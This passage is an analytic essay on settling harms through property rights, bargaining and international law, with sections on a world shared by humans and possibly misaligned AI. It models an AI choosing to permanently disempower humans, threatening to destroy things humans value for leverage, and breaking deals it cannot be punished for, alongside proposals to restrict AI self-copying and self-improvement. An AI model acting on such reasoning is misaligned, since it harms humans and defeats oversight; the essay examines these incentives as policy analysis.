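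Exxon paid for some of the research criticizing these surveys, and not everyone accepted the criticism. In 1993, a government panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point. Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaskan study, disagreed that economists should discard payments people make for moral reasons. Chang quotes him pointing out that nobody estimating the demand for fish had ever left out Catholics who ate it from duty. But those Catholics had actually bought the fish, and their duty concerned what they themselves ate.

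The survey is good evidence that many Americans would have paid something to protect a coast they would never see, but much weaker evidence that the spill made each of them $31 worse off. Similarly, Parfit might have paid for the stranger's treatment, but he would not have been worse off if it had failed without his knowing.

### Sen's paradox

Counting such preferences can also make it impossible to say what a society should choose. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), considers two modest requirements. The first, the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher. The second is a minimal form of liberty, under which at least two people each have one choice that is theirs alone to make. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences at all, no rule can always meet both requirements and still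 give society a best option.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. A prude and a lewd man each rank the three things that could happen to it.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| The prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| The lewd man reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let it corrupt the lewd man further. The lewd man would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more.

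Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is up to the prude, who would rather nobody read it. Whether the lewd man reads it or nobody does is up to the lewd man, who would rather read it. Respecting their liberty therefore means giving the book to the lewd man. But both of them would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by unanimity that outcome ranks higher. The rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

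The general proof builds a circle of the same kind. Let one person decide between x and y, and another between z and w. Suppose their preferences, from best to worst, are

first person: w, x, y, z

second person: y, z, w, x

Liberty requires society to rank x above y, because the first person prefers x, and z above w, because the second person prefers z. Both people prefer w to x and y to z. Society must therefore rank x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x, which is a cycle. Three outcomes are enough for a cycle if the two choices share an option, as in the book example. If both people are given the same choice, they only need to disagree about it.

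Owners of separate property can face the same incentives as the herders in Hardin's overgrazed pasture if they care about what happens to each other's property. Suppose two owners each have a moon. Mining a moon is worth 1 to its owner, but the other owner's dismay at knowing about it is a loss of 2. Each is free to mine, and gains by doing so whatever the other does. If both mine, each ends up with −1, whereas each would have had 0 if neither had mined.

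Sen concluded that unanimity cannot be a universal rule. Someone who follows Dworkin can avoid the circle by ignoring the preferences that cause it. If we count only each man's preferences about his own reading, the lewd man gets the book and neither man has grounds to object. Chang would keep both liberty and unanimity by letting people waive their rights, so the two men could agree that the prude will read it. Whether owners could make such trades depends on their bargaining costs. According to Zamora Bonilla, the philosopher Hun Chung showed in 2019 that individual rights can conflict with unanimity even under more sophisticated assumptions.

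### Being worse off, being right and having a say

Someone who objects to a distant event may be claiming that knowing about it makes them worse off, that it is bad whether or not anyone knows, or that they are entitled to a say in it. People often defend one of these claims and then rely on another. A man who learns that his former wife has remarried may be miserable, but the wedding is not bad and he has no right to stop it. An undiscovered murder is bad, though it distresses no observer. An inspector may be entitled to stop cruelty on a farm without being distressed by it.

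The case against tormenting digital minds needs only the claim that their suffering is bad whether or not anyone knows about it. Basing the case on outsiders' feelings leads to strange results. Suppose an owner's torment does 100 units of harm to one mind, and a million outsiders who hear of it are each harmed by 0.001 units. The total harm would be counted as 1,100 units. Keeping the torment secret would remove 91% of that total, though the victim would suffer just as much. By the same reasoning, slavery would have been less bad in centuries when few free people minded it.

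Adding the outsiders' losses may also count the same pain twice. The outsiders want the torment to stop because it hurts the victim, and the calculation already includes that hurt. Chang notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng would leave people's concern for others' welfare out of such sums for this reason. An outsider's sleepless nights are a separate harm, and it seems fair to count them once. They would add little to the case unless there were very many outsiders, and Hart's argument would still apply to anyone who claimed a veto because of them.

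The claim that an event is bad does not by itself give outsiders a say either. If it did, the majority in Mill's example could ban pork just by being sure that eating it was evil. Suffering minds are victims with a complaint against the owner, which outsiders can take up for them. Destroying the rings wrongs nobody, so if it is bad, it is what Feinberg called a free-floating evil, and he thought such evils almost never justified a criminal law.

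### What happens to a world divided into slices

Dividing the world to settle a conflict works best if each owner cares only about its own share. But Paul Christiano has remarked that powerful agents may have meddling preferences. For instance, an AI that learned some of its values from human writing might also pick up the human tendency to care how other people live.

Suppose humans hold 99 units of the world and an AI holds one. The AI gains 1 from using its own unit as it likes, but loses 0.1 for every unit that humans use in ways it dislikes. If humans use all 99 units in such ways, the AI's total is 1 − 9.9 = −8.9. It would give up its own unit if that persuaded or forced the humans to change how they use just over 10 of theirs. Confirming the humans' ownership of the 99 units would not reduce the AI's loss.

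Jessica Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed prize, so whatever one player gains another loses. With meddling preferences, two owners can both be worse off after a fair division, like the owners of the two moons, or both do better than their shares suggest. If humans and the AI both loved the planetary rings, leaving them alone would please both, whoever owned them. But if humans loved the rings and the AI loved only paperclips, humans would have a reason to interfere in the AI's slice, however small it was, and the AI could exploit that by threatening to make paperclips from the rings first.

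## Can property rights and bargaining settle these harms?

Humans who loved the planet's rings could pay the AI to leave the rings alone. The general argument for such deals comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Most economists of his day wanted governments to tax a smoky factory, make it pay for the damage or move it away from people's homes. Coase argued that, in principle, the factory and its neighbours could settle the matter themselves and would end up with the same amount of smoke whichever side the law favoured.

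### One plant and two owners

Suppose an AI owner gains 60 from running a plant that costs the human owner next door 100. If the human has the right to forbid the plant, the AI would have to pay at least 100 for permission, which is more than the plant is worth to it. If the AI has the right to run the plant, the human can pay it to stop. The AI will accept anything above 60 and the human will offer anything below 100, so they might settle on 80.

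| | Human may forbid the plant | AI may run the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | Human pays AI 80 |
| Does the plant run? | No | No |
| AI's gain | 0 | 80 |
| Human's gain | 0 | −80 |

If the plant were worth 100 and did 60 of damage, it would run in both cases. If a filter costing 20 would end the damage, one side would buy it. In Coase's own example, a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. Bargaining leads to the same number of cattle, or the same $9 fence, whether or not the rancher has to pay for the crops.

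Coase argued that harm is reciprocal. A confectioner's noisy machinery disturbs a doctor next door, but silencing it would hurt the confectioner, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. This approach suits a world that humans share with unaligned AI, because each side only needs to compare prices and doesn't have to agree that the other's aims are worthwhile.

The bargain requires both parties to know who holds the right, since nobody can sell an undefined right. It also involves *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other parties and of negotiating, verifying and enforcing an agreement. Stopping the plant creates a net gain of 40, so if these costs exceed 40, the deal will not happen, and the plant will run if the AI has the right to run it. The law's choice of who holds the right therefore matters most where bargaining is hard. The human also needs enough money, since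 someone who owns only 50 cannot buy out a plant worth 60 to the AI, however much it harms them.

### Would rights for AI keep the peace?

An AI cannot make such a deal under present law, which treats AI systems as property. Nobody has to honour a contract with one, and its owner may take whatever it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes violence more likely. In their model, humans and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means shutting down or retraining the AI if humans do it, and permanently disempowering humans if the AI does.

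| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking back yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could each have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

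A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when the AI submits and humans exploit it, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI would then rather submit than fight. But if a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999 to humans before the transfer, no transfer could leave the AI with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000, so the right would fail. Humans would also be tempted to revoke the right, since everything it gives the AI comes from them.

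Salib and Goldstein prefer contract rights because trade creates new wealth. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from a trade if a court will enforce it. That is far less than the 5,000 at stake in a war, but a war happens once and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. Property and tort rights support contract rights. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized rich merchants' assets until foreigners became reluctant to trade with the country. Tort rights let the AI sue anyone who damages it. Without them, a buyer could threaten the AI instead of offering it a trade.

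The figure of 1,667 ignores the fact that people, and perhaps AIs, value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more trades, but that is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, endless trading is worth

3 / d

which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day and a discount of 5% a year, trade is worth about 21,000 and peace wins easily. With one trade a year, it is worth only 60, and no number of trades is enough. A constant risk that the other side will stop needing the trade has the same effect as a discount.

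Trust matters too, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Let V be the value of long-run trade and p the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Trading is the better choice if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Each side must be 99.9% sure it can trust the other if V is 5,001, but only 17% sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help build this trust.

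They accept that a contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner could leave no court in which to sue. They also accept that an AI would have no incentive to trade if it could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from humans. They expect that point to be far off, because even an AI that is better at every task might hire people for the less valuable ones to save its own time for the rest. To delay it further, they would deny AIs any right to privacy or to copy themselves, and forbid them to improve their own abilities without oversight.

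Peace on these terms could leave humans with much less than 99% of the world. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting and will accept any deal that offers more. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% and humans only 8%, so humans would accept a much worse deal. Mohseni identified this weakness in bargaining.

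The model is also about war, so it doesn't cover harms such as waste heat or escaped organisms. An AI could trade peacefully for decades while its industrial plants warmed the atmosphere everyone shares. But a court can fine an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose, and its neighbours can sue it or pay it to stop.

### AI agents that bargain for everyone

Most harms of this kind go unsettled because dealing with them costs more than it is worth. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could change this by giving each person an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a lorry's agent decides within a fraction of a second whether to pay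 or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. If a factory wants to pollute a poor district, the agents of 10,000 residents can quickly agree on a joint price.

In Krier's proposal, the state would still enforce the contracts, and democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights, for example whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He also thinks governments could pay for agents for people who cannot afford them.

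Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents could dramatically reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare, and leave open the overall effect on welfare. A reader of Krier's essay gave hiring as an example of congestion. According to the reader, AI has made it so easy to send tailored CVs in bulk that employers find it harder to match people to jobs, because the effort of applying no longer shows that an applicant is serious.

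Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can make contracts with one another. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which self-interested language-model agents bargain and can write and carry out agreements. But even perfect agents would bargain only over what their owners can pay for. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that a frictionless market can still fail to account for ecological damage and amplify unequal starting positions.

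### Paying an owner to do what you think is right

Bargaining can also deal with harms that never cross a border. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about the world's poor. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. In another, a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, but instead give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

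The same method suits the two owners who each mine a moon and are distressed by the other's mining. A contract to leave both moons alone would make them both better off, and they could sign it without deciding whether distress at a distant event is a real injury or gives anyone a right to interfere.

An AI that holds one unit of the world could make a similar deal. Suppose it loses 0.1 for each unit that humans use in a way it dislikes, and humans lose 0.05 for each unit whose use they change. If the AI gives humans its own unit, worth 1 to each side, and they change how they use 15 of theirs, the AI gains 1.5 and gives up 1. Humans gain 1 and give up 0.75. Both end up better off than if each had decided alone how to use its own units.

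Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, and she could ask for evidence or have him deposit money that he forfeits if he cheats. She also needs to know that he would have kept eating meat without the deal. Contracts cannot help with that, since even Paul may not know. Similarly, an AI that takes payment to spare a planet's rings may never have intended to touch them.

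Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the likeliest route to a mostly great future. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats between groups with different values could destroy much of that gain.

### A thousand neighbours

Bargaining becomes much harder when many people are affected. Suppose the AI has the right to run the plant, and the plant's damage of 100 falls on 1,000 neighbours, 0.1 each. If each contributed a little over 0.06, they could pay the AI to stop, and all of them would gain. But a neighbour who pays nothing gets the full benefit if the others pay, and one person's contribution will hardly ever decide whether the fund is large enough. If enough neighbours decide not to pay for these reasons, which economists call free riding, the plant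 keeps running.

Giving the neighbours the right to forbid the plant protects them from it, but it can block a plant that is worth having. Suppose the plant is worth 120 to the AI and still does 100 of damage. Half the neighbours lose 0.05 each and the other half lose 0.15, but only each neighbour knows which group they belong to. The AI needs everyone's consent. If it offers more to those who say they lose 0.15, everyone will say so, and paying 0.15 to all 1,000 of them costs 150, which is more than the plant is worth to the AI. The plant stays shut even though everybody knows it would do more good than harm.

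*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that if everyone must agree, and each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others', the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the number of people grows. Easier negotiation does not help, because people gain by exaggerating their losses, and a loyal AI agent would exaggerate for its owner. Agents could help if they could prove their owners' losses, for example from medical records, but no such record shows how much someone values a view.

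To deal with people who hold out for a high price, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Members privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members do best by answering honestly, because anyone who asks too much may prevent the deal. In a club of 1,000, however, one member's figure makes little difference. If the AI pays all the neighbours 0.12, those who lose 0.15 are worse off and have no reason to join. A club that could force them to accept would no longer rely on unanimous consent and would be more like a town council. Krier's second remedy, a tax on people who name very high prices, also needs someone with the power to collect it.

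*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem among companies that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers have less to spend on every company's products, so each company bears only part of the damage it does. A pact to automate less would fail even if negotiating it cost nothing, because each company would gain by breaking it. Coase himself expected private bargaining to fail when smoke affects vast numbers of people. He thought direct regulation might work better in such cases, but warned that regulators also make mistakes and that doing nothing sometimes costs least.

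### Damage that nobody could pay for

Courts can reduce the need for bargaining by making owners pay for the harm they do. The prospect of paying deters owners only up to the value of what they own. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*.

Suppose an experiment is worth 60 to an AI and has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100, so the experiment is not worth doing. But if the AI owns only 1,000, it cannot lose more than that in court. Its expected liability is 1% of 1,000, or 10, so it will go ahead. It will also refuse to spend more than 10 on precautions, even if spending 20 would remove the danger.

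When the Fukushima nuclear disaster struck Japan in 2011, the plant's owner had liability insurance of 120 billion yen. By 2016 the government estimated compensation to victims at 7.9 trillion yen, 66 times as much, and it had already taken control of the company to keep it from collapsing.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the AI had to insure against the full 10,000, the premium would be around 100 and the experiment would no longer be profitable. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the laboratory and charge less if it was safe. American law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together cover about $16 billion. Compensating victims for damage beyond that would take an act of Congress.

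The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, has proposed two changes for advanced AI. Developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and courts could add punitive damages. Weil would charge for the catastrophe in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Suppose the experiment also has a 10% chance of a minor accident that does 50 of damage. If a court adds 900 to the bill for a minor accident, the AI expects to pay 95 for minor accidents and 10 for the catastrophe. The sum, 105, equals the total damage it expects to cause, and it can afford every bill.

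Salib and Goldstein would also penalize AIs for more than the harm they have done so far. If an AI broke a rule against gathering power, they would base the penalty on how much the breach had helped it become ungovernable.

None of this works for a harm that comes without warning and leaves no surviving victims or courts. After vacuum decay, nobody could make a claim and no insurer could pay one, so insurers would have no reason to charge the right premium.

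### When payment for stopping rewards starting

Paying an owner to stop a harmful activity can make it more profitable to start one. Suppose a plant costs the AI 30 to build and earns only 1 a year, too little to justify building it for the income. If the plant does 100 of damage a year to a neighbour who has no right to forbid it, the AI can build it, accept 80 to close it, and make a profit of 50. The neighbour cannot safely refuse, because once the plant exists the AI gains by running it. After closing the plant, the AI can build another.

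Coase saw that a rancher might enlarge the herd to get a larger payment from the farmer. He treated this as manoeuvring before a deal that would not affect the number of cattle in the long run. That may be right for one rancher and one farmer who reach a permanent agreement. It is less convincing if the rancher can buy more land elsewhere, or if other ranchers hear about the payment.

Chemical factories provided a test when governments began paying them to destroy HFC-23, a by-product that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories earned carbon credits worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that Russian plants had produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. By then, the European Union had stopped accepting such credits from industrial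 projects.

Ord recognises this danger, giving the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks it could waste much of the value of moral trade but would rarely make things worse than no trade at all, because buyers who saw their offers backfiring would stop making them. His argument is less reassuring if the owner is tormenting minds and the buyers cannot bear to stop making offers.

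A single payment combined with a ban keeps people from creating new harms in order to be paid to stop. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing, which is a strong objection to the scheme. But because the law also ended the owners' right to hold slaves, nobody could enslave more people and ask for another payment. The simplest solution is to give victims the right to refuse the harm from the start, because an AI that has to buy their permission gains nothing by building a harmful plant just to be paid to close it.

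### Breaches that nobody can punish

How far a contract can be relied on depends on the penalty for breaking it. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's observation that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to misuse it later, because nobody can enforce the promise against them. An AI stronger than every court would be in that position, and so would a human majority that signed contracts with a weak AI. Krier hopes that public records and automatic audits would make cheating more embarrassing. Embarrassment may restrain a politician who needs votes, but an AI that needs no one's approval could ignore it.

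The deposits that Ord describes can help if a third party holds them and is strong enough to resist both sides. An AI that would gain 60 from a secret breach, with a one in four chance of discovery, would need more than 240 at stake to be deterred.

Distance weakens any penalty for breaking a deal. Suppose humans send useful designs by radio to an AI ten light years away in exchange for its leaving a moon alone. If the AI breaks the deal, humans learn of it ten years later, and the designs already on their way keep arriving for another ten years. The AI therefore receives designs for 20 years after the breach. If it values the future 2% less each year, losing the designs after 20 years matters only two thirds as much to it as losing them immediately. At 1,000 light years, the penalty has effectively no weight. A more patient AI would give the penalty more weight. Humans could instead send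 designs only after seeing that the AI had kept its word, but then the AI would have to trust them.

### Which harms can owners bargain over?

A gap that lets sunlight reach Earth through a swarm of solar collectors is among the best cases for a bargain. One owner controls the collectors, and the people of Earth could negotiate through one body. The gap is easy to see, and the owner could reopen it soon after a dispute. Sparing Earth would use up at most a few millionths of the Sun's output. If humans had an established right to sunlight, they would not have to pay for it. Moons and planetary rings near their owners are also good cases because people can check them by telescope, though paying an owner who never planned to touch them would be a waste.

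Waste heat affects everyone, so bargaining between individuals would fail. But if some authority first set a limit, owners could trade shares of it. The United States did this for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, with a 1990 law that capped emissions from power plants and let companies trade allowances. Those emissions fell by about two thirds over two decades, partly because of other rules. Releasing 1,900 TW of heat would warm the planet as much as doubling carbon dioxide. If that were the limit, an owner with 1% of the allowances could release 19 TW, about as much as humanity does today. Some authority would similarly need to assign ownership of unclaimed stars before anyone could bargain over them. Hanson's settlers race because nobody owns the next oasis, so nobody can sell it or agree to leave it alone.

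Bargaining also suits gene drives that spread only above a threshold frequency, because two governments can negotiate before a release and a few strays do little harm. Bargaining works less well for a drive or virus that can spread from a handful of animals, because one person can release it. A contract between Australia and New Zealand about the rabbit virus would not have bound the farmer who allegedly smuggled it into New Zealand.

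Bargaining over polluted information works only where someone controls what gets submitted. Curl's payments for reports attracted junk, but a project could instead ask strangers for a $20 deposit and return it if the report was honest. Someone who sent 1,000 invented reports would lose $20,000. However, a deposit would put off some honest people with little money, and nobody can charge one for adding a page to the open web.

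Tormented minds are the hardest case for moral trade. Outsiders can offer money to stop the torment, but the price depends on what they can afford, not on how much the victims suffer, and the victims have no part in the deal. The tort rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would in principle let a digital mind sue its owner, but a mind sealed inside that owner's computer cannot reach a court, and outsiders cannot reliably tell what the computer is running. Payment would still be better than nothing if outsiders could not forbid the torment but could confirm that it had stopped.

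Dangerous experiments and organisms that spread without limit meet almost none of the conditions for settling harms through property rights and bargaining. Everyone is a potential victim, the damage can exceed all the wealth in the world, and it may be done before anyone can sue. Paying 99 of 100 reckless laboratories to stop still leaves the last one able to destroy what the payments were meant to protect. Krier accepts this limit on his own proposal. He writes that someone who means to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and he would have the state forbid such acts.

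## What does international law say about harm across borders?

A government can ban the release of pathogens, as Krier proposes, but only within its own territory. The closest equivalent between states is the *no-harm rule*, which forbids a state to let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another state's territory. Lawyers call this damage *transboundary harm*. A state controls its territory much as an owner controls property, so disputes between states over smoke, mines and fallout are the best evidence of how law works when nobody governs both sides.

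### Smoke across the border

The rule grew out of a dispute about a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, seven miles north of the United States. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the two awards that settled the dispute. The smelter released sulphur from the ore as sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages plants. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two chimneys 409 feet high and greatly increased its output, and by 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The smoke drifted down a narrow valley into Washington State, where it injured crops and trees.

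J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it was causing damage and paid several farmers, much as Coase would have expected. An American smelter in the same valley had earlier bought the right to send smoke over the land of some 50 owners, but it was unclear whether Washington's laws let a Canadian company do the same. In 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle claims without its board's consent, and the private deals stopped.

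The American government had already protested in 1927. The two governments referred the matter to a joint commission, which in 1931 assessed the damage through the end of that year at $350,000. The company began turning some of its sulphur into acid and fertiliser. Its emissions fell from about 10,000 tons a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932, partly because of the Depression, but had doubled by 1935. That year the two countries signed a treaty in which Canada accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the $350,000. They left the remaining questions to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian.

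In April 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for damage to land between 1932 and October 1937. They rejected most of the other claims. They saw no proof that the smoke had hurt cattle or town property, and considered shopkeepers' losses from poorer customers too indirect. They also denied compensation for seeds that dead trees might have dropped. The United States also complained that the smelter was dumping slag (molten waste rock) in the Columbia River, but offered no evidence, so the arbitrators made no finding.

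The arbitrators thought they knew too little to write permanent controls, so they ordered experiments over three growing seasons, at Canada's expense. Scientists tracked the smoke with balloons and aeroplanes. They found that on summer mornings, gas that had gathered high in the valley overnight sank as the sun warmed the ground, and reached every monitoring station almost at once. A warning from a monitor would come too late, so the smelter had to cut its emissions before sunrise.

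The final award, in March 1941, set hourly limits of between zero and 11 tons of sulphur, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and how well the air mixed. If a monitor six miles downriver showed 0.3 parts per million for 40 minutes in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them in still air. Either government could inspect the plant. The arbitrators rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever readings passed a limit, because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

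The arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case between the United States and Canada knew of no earlier international case about air pollution, so they drew mainly on the US Supreme Court's decisions in suits between American states. They concluded that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada was therefore responsible for the conduct of the private company that ran the smelter.

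Another precedent they cited shows how much risk a neighbour may have to accept. The Swiss canton of Solothurn had won a court order against a shooting range in Aargau that endangered its territory. When Aargau offered to improve the range, Solothurn demanded that it remove all danger. The federal court thought this went too far and held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the canton's interior. That standard protects neighbours well if a state cares about its own people, but an AI with nobody living on its land would take few precautions at home, so the standard would require few near the border.

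### A duty to try

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered the idea in 1949. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. The court decided that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies two conditions in the judgment: the state must know of the danger and be able to do something reasonable about it. Britain won compensation, but Albania did not agree to a settlement until 1992.

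In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm widened the rule against cross-border harm. Principle 21 of its declaration says each state may exploit its own resources, but must ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The declaration was not a treaty, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a general duty of this kind had become part of international law.

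The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turned the duty into a procedure. The commission is a body of legal experts that the UN asks to write down and develop international law. Its articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to another state "through their physical consequences". The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on the articles.

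Under the articles, a state must assess the risk before it authorises a hazardous activity, notify the states that might suffer and wait up to six months for their replies. It must then consult them to seek a fair balance of interests. If they cannot agree, it may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. Consultation makes states share their evidence, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend for the unilateralist's curse, but the state that wants the project still makes the final decision.

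States must exercise *due diligence* to prevent harm across borders, which is a duty of conduct, not of result. Suppose laboratories in two countries leak the same virus. One government had inspected its laboratory and enforced strict rules, and the leak came from a fault nobody could have foreseen. The other had ignored reports of broken seals. Only the second government has broken the law, even though both leaks made people in neighbouring countries equally ill.

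A 2010 judgment by the International Court of Justice showed how weak the duty to consult may be. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina before properly informing their joint river commission. The judges found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved illegal pollution. One mill had been running since 2007, and they let it continue. Argentina's only remedy was the court's statement that Uruguay had broken that duty.

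In July 2025, the court explained the duty more fully in an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The International Court of Justice (2025) held that the duty also applies when many states and companies together cause significant harm, even if any one state's share is hard to work out. It rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covered only direct damage by one state to another. Advisory opinions carry authority but are not binding. This was only the fifth that the court had issued unanimously, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

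Under the opinion, states must do more to prevent harm as it becomes more likely or more serious. They must also act on plausible signs of a risk without waiting for scientific certainty. Governments must regulate companies, and a government that doesn't is responsible for its own failure to do so. A state can be in breach without anyone proving that it caused particular damage. For compensation, however, the court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the damage.

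### Paying without fault

Under a due diligence standard, victims bear any harm that occurs even though everyone was careful. Strict liability would instead require the state that allowed the activity to compensate them, even though it had done nothing wrong.

States have accepted strict liability for very few activities. The clearest example is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state absolutely liable, without proof of fault, for damage that its space objects do on the ground or to aircraft in flight. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about a fifth of Canada's costs, without admitting liability.

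The convention requires proof of fault for damage in space. After a Russian and an American satellite collided in 2009, neither government brought a claim. If a small fragment of that debris hit another satellite years later, its owner would also have to show which of the two satellites the fragment came from.

In 2006 the International Law Commission drafted principles to fill the gap for other hazardous activities. They call for prompt compensation, and for operators to be liable without proof of fault and to hold insurance or similar security. These principles are not binding either.

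### Fallout over the Pacific

The closest legal precedent for one owner's dangerous experiments is a pair of cases about nuclear tests. France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above its Pacific territories between 1966 and 1974, and fallout reached other countries. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973. Six weeks later, the International Court of Justice ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and sent no lawyers to the hearings. It began a new series of tests the month after the order and tested again in 1974.

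French leaders then said publicly that the 1974 series would be their last in the atmosphere. In December, the court held by nine votes to six that these promises bound France, so the cases no longer had a purpose. It did not decide whether the fallout was illegal. France moved its tests underground, and in 1995 the court refused New Zealand's request to revive its case over those tests.

France ended its atmospheric tests under heavy diplomatic pressure and once it could test underground. The International Court of Justice could not have forced it to stop. The court's power over a state depends on that state's consent, and France withdrew its general consent in January 1974. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but France has a veto there. If one test had carried a real chance of destroying everything, an order that arrived in six weeks would have been fast enough,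 but it would have worked only if France obeyed it.

### Which harms does the law reach?

The law fits escaped organisms best, because the harm is physical and investigators can often trace a strain to its source. If New Zealand planned to release gene drives that could reach Australia's possums, it would have to assess the danger and consult Australia first. A state's duty to prevent harm by individuals is weaker. When a farmer allegedly smuggled the rabbit virus into New Zealand in 1997, the country it came from would have broken the no-harm rule only if it had failed to take reasonable steps to stop such people. Mirror bacteria and dangerous physics experiments could count as risks with a "low probability of disaster" under the articles. But the state that hosts the laboratory assesses the risk, and its scientists may want the experiment most.

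International law is harder to apply to waste heat. Today, the waste heat of an owner with 1% of the world's energy use warms the planet by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, which is too little to measure or to count as significant. Victims could perhaps show that a state had failed to limit its industries, because the court considered the combined effect of many sources in its 2025 opinion, and because power stations' output is easier to measure than the damage. To win compensation for a particular drought, they would still have to link part of it to one owner's heat.

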